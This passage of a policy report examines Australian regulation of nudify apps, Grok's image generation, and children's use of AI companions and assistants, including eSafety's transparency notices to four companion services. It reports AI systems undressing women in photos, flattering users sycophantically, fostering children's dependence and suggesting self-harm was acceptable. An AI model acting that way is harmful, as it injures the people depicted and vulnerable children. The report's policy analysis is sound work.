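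These notices largely avoid the gap that the codes and standards leave. Section 86B did not require a complaint, an identified victim or a child, and it had no exemption for services with age checks. eSafety could therefore use it against the three services that returned under a new owner, if they still mainly make fake nudes.

The order to remove "information about" a service could be too broad. Read literally, it might cover a news report or research paper that names the service. The draft allowed the Administrative Review Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, to reconsider a notice. It also required eSafety to publish how many notices it gives each year.

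The main weakness of the draft notices is that they went only to app stores and search engines. The website stayed online, and anyone who knew its address or saw it advertised on social media could still reach it. Telecompaper describes "removal and blocking notices", which may mean that Parliament added a stronger power, such as ordering internet providers to block a site, or may just describe the draft's order to remove "access to" a service. The Senate committee's report on the bill, tabled five days before the final vote, outlined the takedown powers under headings for removal notices and link deletion notices, but had no heading for blocking. If Parliament did create a separate blocking power, it probably did so after that report.

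The penalties may also have changed. In the draft, a company that ignored a fake nude notice faced the same maximum as for other removal notices, about A$10.9 million. Each day counted separately, so ten days of delay would raise the maximum to about A$109 million. The draft delayed the higher penalties for other removal notices by a year, but Telecompaper reports higher penalties among the powers already in effect. It is unclear whether the new maximum of 5% of global revenue applies to fake nude notices. This matters for Google and Apple because even A$109 million is a small sum for them.

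The European Union has gone further by banning the products themselves. Since 2 December 2026, no one may offer a nudify app on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against non-consensual images, and the maximum penalty is €35 million. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026), researchers Benjamin Shultz and Alexios Mantzarlis tested the ten most popular nudify websites and found nine still accessible from at least two EU countries. They uploaded an AI-generated picture of a woman to each site. Eight removed clothing from it, and six undressed her completely without payment. The only safeguard they found was a tick box for users to confirm they had the necessary consent.

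The audit took place when the ban had only just begun, so it shows only that operators did not leave in advance. Regulators may still force them out. Australia's approach relies less on operators' cooperation, because Apple and Google have Australian businesses to protect and will probably comply. It would be worth repeating the test from Australian addresses, both through a search engine and by visiting each site directly.

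The notices will also matter more from late 2027, when the codes and standards are due to end. eSafety would then lose both rules it used in its nudify cases but keep the notices.

### Grok and general-purpose tools

The word "predominantly" suits a website that only undresses people but is a poor fit for Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. Around the end of 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress women in photographs or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. eSafety said in January 2026 that reports about Grok had risen from almost none to several in a couple of weeks, and it wrote to X to ask about its safeguards. Later that month, X announced restrictions on editing pictures of real people. Wells, quoted in The Nightly's *Social media laws*, has since cited her intervention over Grok as an example of how a minister can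 use rule-making powers.

A fake nude notice would probably not have been available against Grok. Grok's makers designed it to answer questions, write text and produce all kinds of images, and most people use it for those things. The test in the September draft depends on the share of a tool's use that is for making fake nudes, not on how many it makes. If a general-purpose tool made ten million images a day and 1% were fake nudes, it would produce 20 times as many as a dedicated website that made only fake nudes, 5,000 a day, but only the website would meet the test.

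The limit is reasonable because an app store that removed X would cut off millions of people from lawful posts over one feature, and because the government had promised to protect legitimate AI services. For a tool like Grok, eSafety can instead order the removal of individual images and enforce the codes and standards that protect children. From late 2027 it will also be able to ask whether the company foresaw the misuse and took appropriate action.

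Cases involving smaller tools will be harder. A nudify operator could relaunch its product as a photo editor, with undressing as one feature among many. The second half of the test is meant to cover such products, because it is based on how people use a tool, whatever its maker calls it. But eSafety would need evidence of that use, and the operator holds most of it.

### Kate Chaney's proposal

Kate Chaney, an independent member of the House of Representatives, proposed a criminal offence in July 2025, before the government announced its own plan. Accounts of her bill differ. Rintoul describes a ban on downloading tools for making sexual deepfakes in general, as well as images used to train nudify apps. Henry says it would have made it a crime to download, access, supply or offer access to tools whose sole or dominant purpose was to create child sexual abuse material. Henry's narrower description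 fits better with the 15-year maximum sentence that Rintoul reports, which matches the existing maximum for possessing child abuse material.

Such an offence could apply to someone who runs a model on a home computer, whom a notice to a search engine cannot stop. Police could also act before the person had made any image. On Henry's account, however, the bill would have done little to protect adult women, and the operator of an ordinary nudify service could have argued that its dominant purpose was to undress adults.

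The government did not adopt the bill. Wells called Chaney's work "good" but said she wanted to stop the tools "at the source", by which she meant acting through app stores, websites and platforms. The two approaches are compatible. A possession offence would cover offline tools, which removal notices cannot reach because a downloaded model no longer depends on any of those companies.

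## AI companions, chatbots and age checks for children

The person at risk from a chatbot is usually the child using it. In 2026 eSafety surveyed a representative sample of 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17 and found that 79% had used an AI companion or an AI assistant (a general-purpose chatbot for tasks such as homework, search and writing), but only 8% had used a companion. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, published in March 2026, applies these shares to a population of about 2.5 million children, which gives about 2 million who have used either kind of chatbot, including about 200,000 who have used a companion.

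The 200,000 includes children who tried a companion only once. Only 4% of children, or about 100,000, had used one in the previous four weeks. The most popular was Character.AI, which 5% of children had ever used, followed by Chai (1%), Chub AI (0.4%) and Nomi (0.3%). The Nomi figure is very rough because it represents about six children in the sample.

### Children who confide in assistants

AI companions appear as characters, such as friends, romantic partners or anime figures, and UTS (2026) describes them as highly affirming and sycophantic. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) adds that companions typically express affection and remember personal details, and that some message the user first. AI assistants do less of this, but children take personal problems to them too.

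Of the children who had used either kind of chatbot, 54% had done so for what eSafety calls "companion-type purposes". This category is broad and includes asking for advice about physical health, which a third of users had done. Many people also use a search engine for that. By a narrower measure, 22% had chatted about their feelings or challenges in their lives. That is more than 400,000 children, about twice as many as have ever used an AI companion. A rule that covered only products marketed as companions would miss at least half of the children who confide in a chatbot.

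Most users (85%) said a chatbot had made them feel something positive, and 47% said one had made them feel something negative. Far fewer reported serious incidents. Among users aged 13 to 17, 4% said a chatbot had talked to them about kissing or sex. Among all users, 3% said one had suggested it was okay to do something that might hurt them. That is about 60,000 children, and others may not have wanted to report it in a survey.

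The worst known cases come from overseas and involve both companions and assistants. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, died by suicide after a long romantic exchange with a Character.AI companion, and Adam Raine died after extensive conversations with ChatGPT. Fraser and colleagues say such cases show plausible ways chatbots could seriously harm vulnerable people, but do not establish that chatbots generally cause extreme outcomes.

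### The notices to four companies

On 16 October 2025 eSafety sent transparency notices to the companies behind Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi. It asked how they checked ages, enforced their terms of service, staffed their safety work, trained and tested their AI models, and screened users' prompts and the chatbots' replies. eSafety said a company that did not answer risked a penalty of up to A$825,000 a day. It chose the four services because they were among the most popular AI companions with children, and said the choice did not mean they were worse than others.

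None of the companies had robust age checks from July to September 2025, the period the answers covered. They relied on users to state their age, on app store ratings, or on both. Apple's store enforced its ratings only if a parent had switched on parental controls. Chai took no action even when it found users below its minimum age.

The other answers varied more.

| July to September 2025 | Character.AI | Chai | Chub AI | Nomi |
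|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directed users to help after self-harm prompts | Yes | No, according to eSafety | No | No |
| Screened prompts for self-harm | All models | Some models | No models | Half of models |
| Screened replies | All relevant models | All but one relevant model | No models | Some models |
| Safety staff | 37 | 6.5 | None | None |
| Tested models by trying to provoke harmful output | All models | All models | Some models | Some models |

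Nomi had seven employees in total and said they shared the safety work. It did not screen prompts or replies for pornography on its main in-house model, which probably matters more than the number of models it did screen. Chub AI screened prompts for child sexual exploitation material on just over half of its models, using only a list of banned words. It said it had chosen models it believed were less likely to produce adult content, but it had no way to check what they produced.

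Nomi suspended users for seven days if they repeatedly asked for child sexual exploitation material, a response eSafety considered inadequate. Neither Nomi nor Chai said that it reported such material to the authorities, although the Unlawful Material Standards require companion services to do so. If either company failed to report it, eSafety could seek a penalty directly.

Character.AI looks best in the table, but it had 1,527 confirmed reports about child sexual exploitation worldwide, compared with 47 for Chub AI, eight for Chai and two for Nomi. It is a larger company and had more people to review reports, so the counts are weak evidence of which product was safest.

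### What the companies changed

Character.AI introduced age assurance for Australian users in early 2026 and removed open-ended chat for under-18s. Inman Grant credited the company with "taking important steps to uplift its safety practices", according to Biometric Update's *Companion chatbots not doing enough to protect kids*.

Chai now requires a paid subscription to chat in Australia. This will stop some children, but paying does not prove that a user is an adult. Chai told eSafety that the change was in place by 8 March 2026, the day before the Age-Restricted Material Codes took effect for AI services, so the codes may have prompted it as much as the notice did. Nomi added a hidden instruction telling its companions to reject child sexual exploitation and encouragement of self-harm. When eSafety published the report, Nomi had only promised "further age assurance functionality".

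Chub AI blocked all Australian users on 1 October 2025, two weeks before eSafety sent its notices, according to eSafety's own report. eSafety still lists the block among the changes that followed the notices. Earlier contact with the regulator or the approaching codes may have led to the decision. Before the block, some Australian searches for companions on Chub AI returned a message that the law restricted the content, followed by the advice "Please use a VPN".

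### Checking the companies' answers

eSafety did not run technical tests to verify any of these answers, and its report leaves some points unclear. It lists Chai among the companies that did not direct users to help after a self-harm prompt, but also records Chai's statement that a special model gave such users "resources and de-escalation". For Nomi, one passage puts the share of models with no screening of replies for self-harm at 17%, and another puts it at 83%. Someone could check the first point by typing test prompts into the app, but the second would require access to Nomi's systems.

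In November 2026, Inman Grant called for regulators to have the power and technical skill to examine platforms and AI systems independently. She argued that company policies and assurances cannot establish whether safeguards work, according to Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*.

The new law may partly address this. The Senate committee's report on the bill outlines provisions on data access schemes and "sock puppet identities", or fake accounts. A tester with such an account could pose as a 13-year-old and record the chatbot's replies. This would show how the product behaves in those conversations, but not how the company trained it or how often real children receive similar replies.

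### What the codes require of chatbots

Under the Age-Restricted Material Codes, a companion provider must either stop its chatbot from generating sexually explicit and other age-restricted material for all users or use appropriate age assurance to keep children away from that material. It must also provide crisis and mental health information. Medium-risk services may operate without age checks if they have extra protections that stop children from generating age-restricted material.

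The codes also apply to app stores, which had until September 2026 to assess their risks and must use age assurance for apps rated for adults. Apple announced such checks for Australia in February. The checks should make store ratings more useful than they were in 2025, but they do not cover chatbots that people open in a web browser.

eSafety said in March 2026 that it was monitoring compliance and would draw on the four companies' answers. No chatbot provider had faced formal action under these codes for systemic non-compliance before the nudify case in May.

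Fraser and colleagues compared the Australian code that covers chatbots with laws in New York and California and with OpenAI's own safety policies. They found the code strong on what they call "locks and blocks", meaning age gates and content filters, and very strong on holding companies accountable. It was weaker on harmful relationships between users and chatbots. For example, a companion chatbot could pass every content check and still encourage a lonely 13-year-old to talk to it all night. Fraser and colleagues considered OpenAI's policies world-leading on these relationships but weak on accountability.

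### The dispute over age checks

The codes became part of a wider argument about age assurance that began with social media. In November 2024 Parliament passed a law requiring social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts, and it took effect in December 2025. The law covers services that have a significant purpose of letting people interact with each other, so it generally does not apply to chatbots that talk to one user at a time. But it can affect chatbots inside a social network, such as Grok on X, because children without an account cannot use them there.

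The government also commissioned a trial of age assurance technology. The trial's final report, in 2025, concluded that age checks could work in Australia but that no single method suited every service. Estimating age from a face was least reliable for people close to the age limit, where accuracy matters most. A chatbot company that must exclude 17-year-olds can ask everyone who looks younger than 21 for further proof of age. A higher cut-off catches more children but also requires more adults to show an identity document.

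Age checks raise privacy concerns because adults have to prove their age too. These concerns are stronger for AI companions than for most websites, because people discuss their mental health and sex lives with them. If a company stored identity documents alongside conversations, a single data breach could expose both. An outside firm can reduce the risk by checking the document and telling the chatbot company only whether the user is old enough, but users then have to trust that firm. The Senate committee considered concerns about age assurance in the 2026 bill, including privacy, proportionality and the effect on access to lawful services.

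Children can also get around the checks, for example by using an adult's account or a VPN. The extra effort may still put some of them off, as with blocked nudify services.

*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) argues that age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans failed on social media and that lawmakers are now copying them for chatbots. Ambrose prefers parental controls, transparency and safeguards aimed at documented harms, so that children keep access to useful tools. This is a good argument against banning children from assistants, which most of them already use. It is less convincing for companions that offer sexual role-play, and parental controls protect only children whose parents switch them on.

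Sophie Scamps, an independent member of parliament, objects that keeping children off social media does not change the platforms. In *Speaking to the Strengthening Enforcement for Social Media Minimum Age Bill*, she argued that too many platforms remain "fundamentally unsafe by design" and that young people can find support online that they don't have nearby.

The bill she was discussing suggests the under-16 law had been difficult to enforce. It passed the House of Representatives on 1 July 2026, less than seven months after the law took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *House of Representatives passed Online Safety Amendment*. The Institute of Public Affairs' *Coercive new powers for eSafety to enforce u16 social media ban* (2026) said the bill would double the fines and attributed it to the government's "apparent desperation to catch someone". The institute opposes the law,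 and its view of the government's motive is not evidence of how many platforms were complying. The Australian Government has said a formal review must begin before December 2027.

eSafety's survey offers a starting point for measuring whether age checks work on chatbots. It found that 5% of children had accessed a chatbot app intended for adults, including 2% who had accessed an adult companion app. Checks on adult-rated apps alone would therefore have affected only about a quarter of the children who had used a companion. If eSafety repeats its question about the previous four weeks, it could see whether use has fallen since the codes began.

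### Simulated intimacy as a harm

The September 2026 draft of the duty of care bill did not list chatbots among the harms to children. Kate Chaney, the independent MP who had earlier proposed an offence for nudify tools, moved an amendment to add them, and the government accepted it in October. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had said the night before the House vote that stories of people calling a chatbot their best friend should be "a huge wake up call".

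Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026) quotes the Guardian's account of the wording. The amendment has two conditions, and a chatbot's material or conduct must meet both:

- it "simulates emotional intimacy"; and
- it "encourages or fosters a child's dependence on it in place of human relationships".

The House passed this text on 28 October, before the Senate amended it. It does not stop children from using chatbots, as Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* points out. An assistant that comforts a child after a bad day might meet the first condition but not the second.

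The test under the codes is whether a chatbot produced a forbidden kind of material, which a regulator can often judge from a single reply. A child's dependence on a chatbot develops over weeks, and every message may be harmless. It may come from features such as memory, constant flattery or a message asking why the child has been away. A company would probably have to change how the product works to prevent dependence, since there may be no particular reply to filter out. Rys Farthing drew a similar distinction in evidence to an earlier inquiry, quoted in the Parliament of Australia's *Complementary and alternate approaches to online safety*. She said Australian regulation focused on "which piece of content is what and which user is what" when it could also examine "how platforms engineer risk".

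Formally, however, the amendment extends the list of harmful material and conduct. The September draft had a separate list of design features, which the Australian Government wrote with social media in mind. That list included endless feeds, recommendations, view counts and disappearing posts, but not a chatbot's memory, invented personality or unprompted messages. The minister could add features later.

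Wayne Warburton, a psychologist at Macquarie University, supports protecting children from addictive design in chatbots as well as in games and social media. In the university's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law*, he says he has seen the "sometimes devastating effects" of digital addictions first-hand. His account covers digital products in general, so it is weaker evidence about AI companions.

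The quoted wording leaves unclear what counts as emotional intimacy and how much reliance amounts to dependence. The phrase "in place of human relationships" may be the hardest part to prove. Fraser and colleagues report that companions often complement human relationships, and that loneliness is neither necessary nor sufficient for intense use. A company can see that a child chats for five hours a day, but not whether the child also has friends. eSafety may therefore have to rely on signs in the conversations, such as a companion discouraging a child from seeing other people or making the child feel guilty for logging off.

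Under the amendment, a company that wants to offer intimate companions to adults still has to tell adults from children, which brings back the accuracy and privacy problems of age checks. The alternative is to make the product less intimate for everyone.

Fraser and colleagues wanted lawmakers to go further and impose an open-ended duty of care on companion providers, to address the power a company gains over people attached to its product. The Act's duty is general in form, but UTS noted that the September draft tied it to protection from harmful content and conduct. Chaney's amendment adds one more harm to that list and protects only children. An adult who becomes dependent on a companion would have to rely on another part of the Act, such as the protection against encouragement of self-harm.

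The amendment takes effect with the rest of the duty of care, in late 2027.
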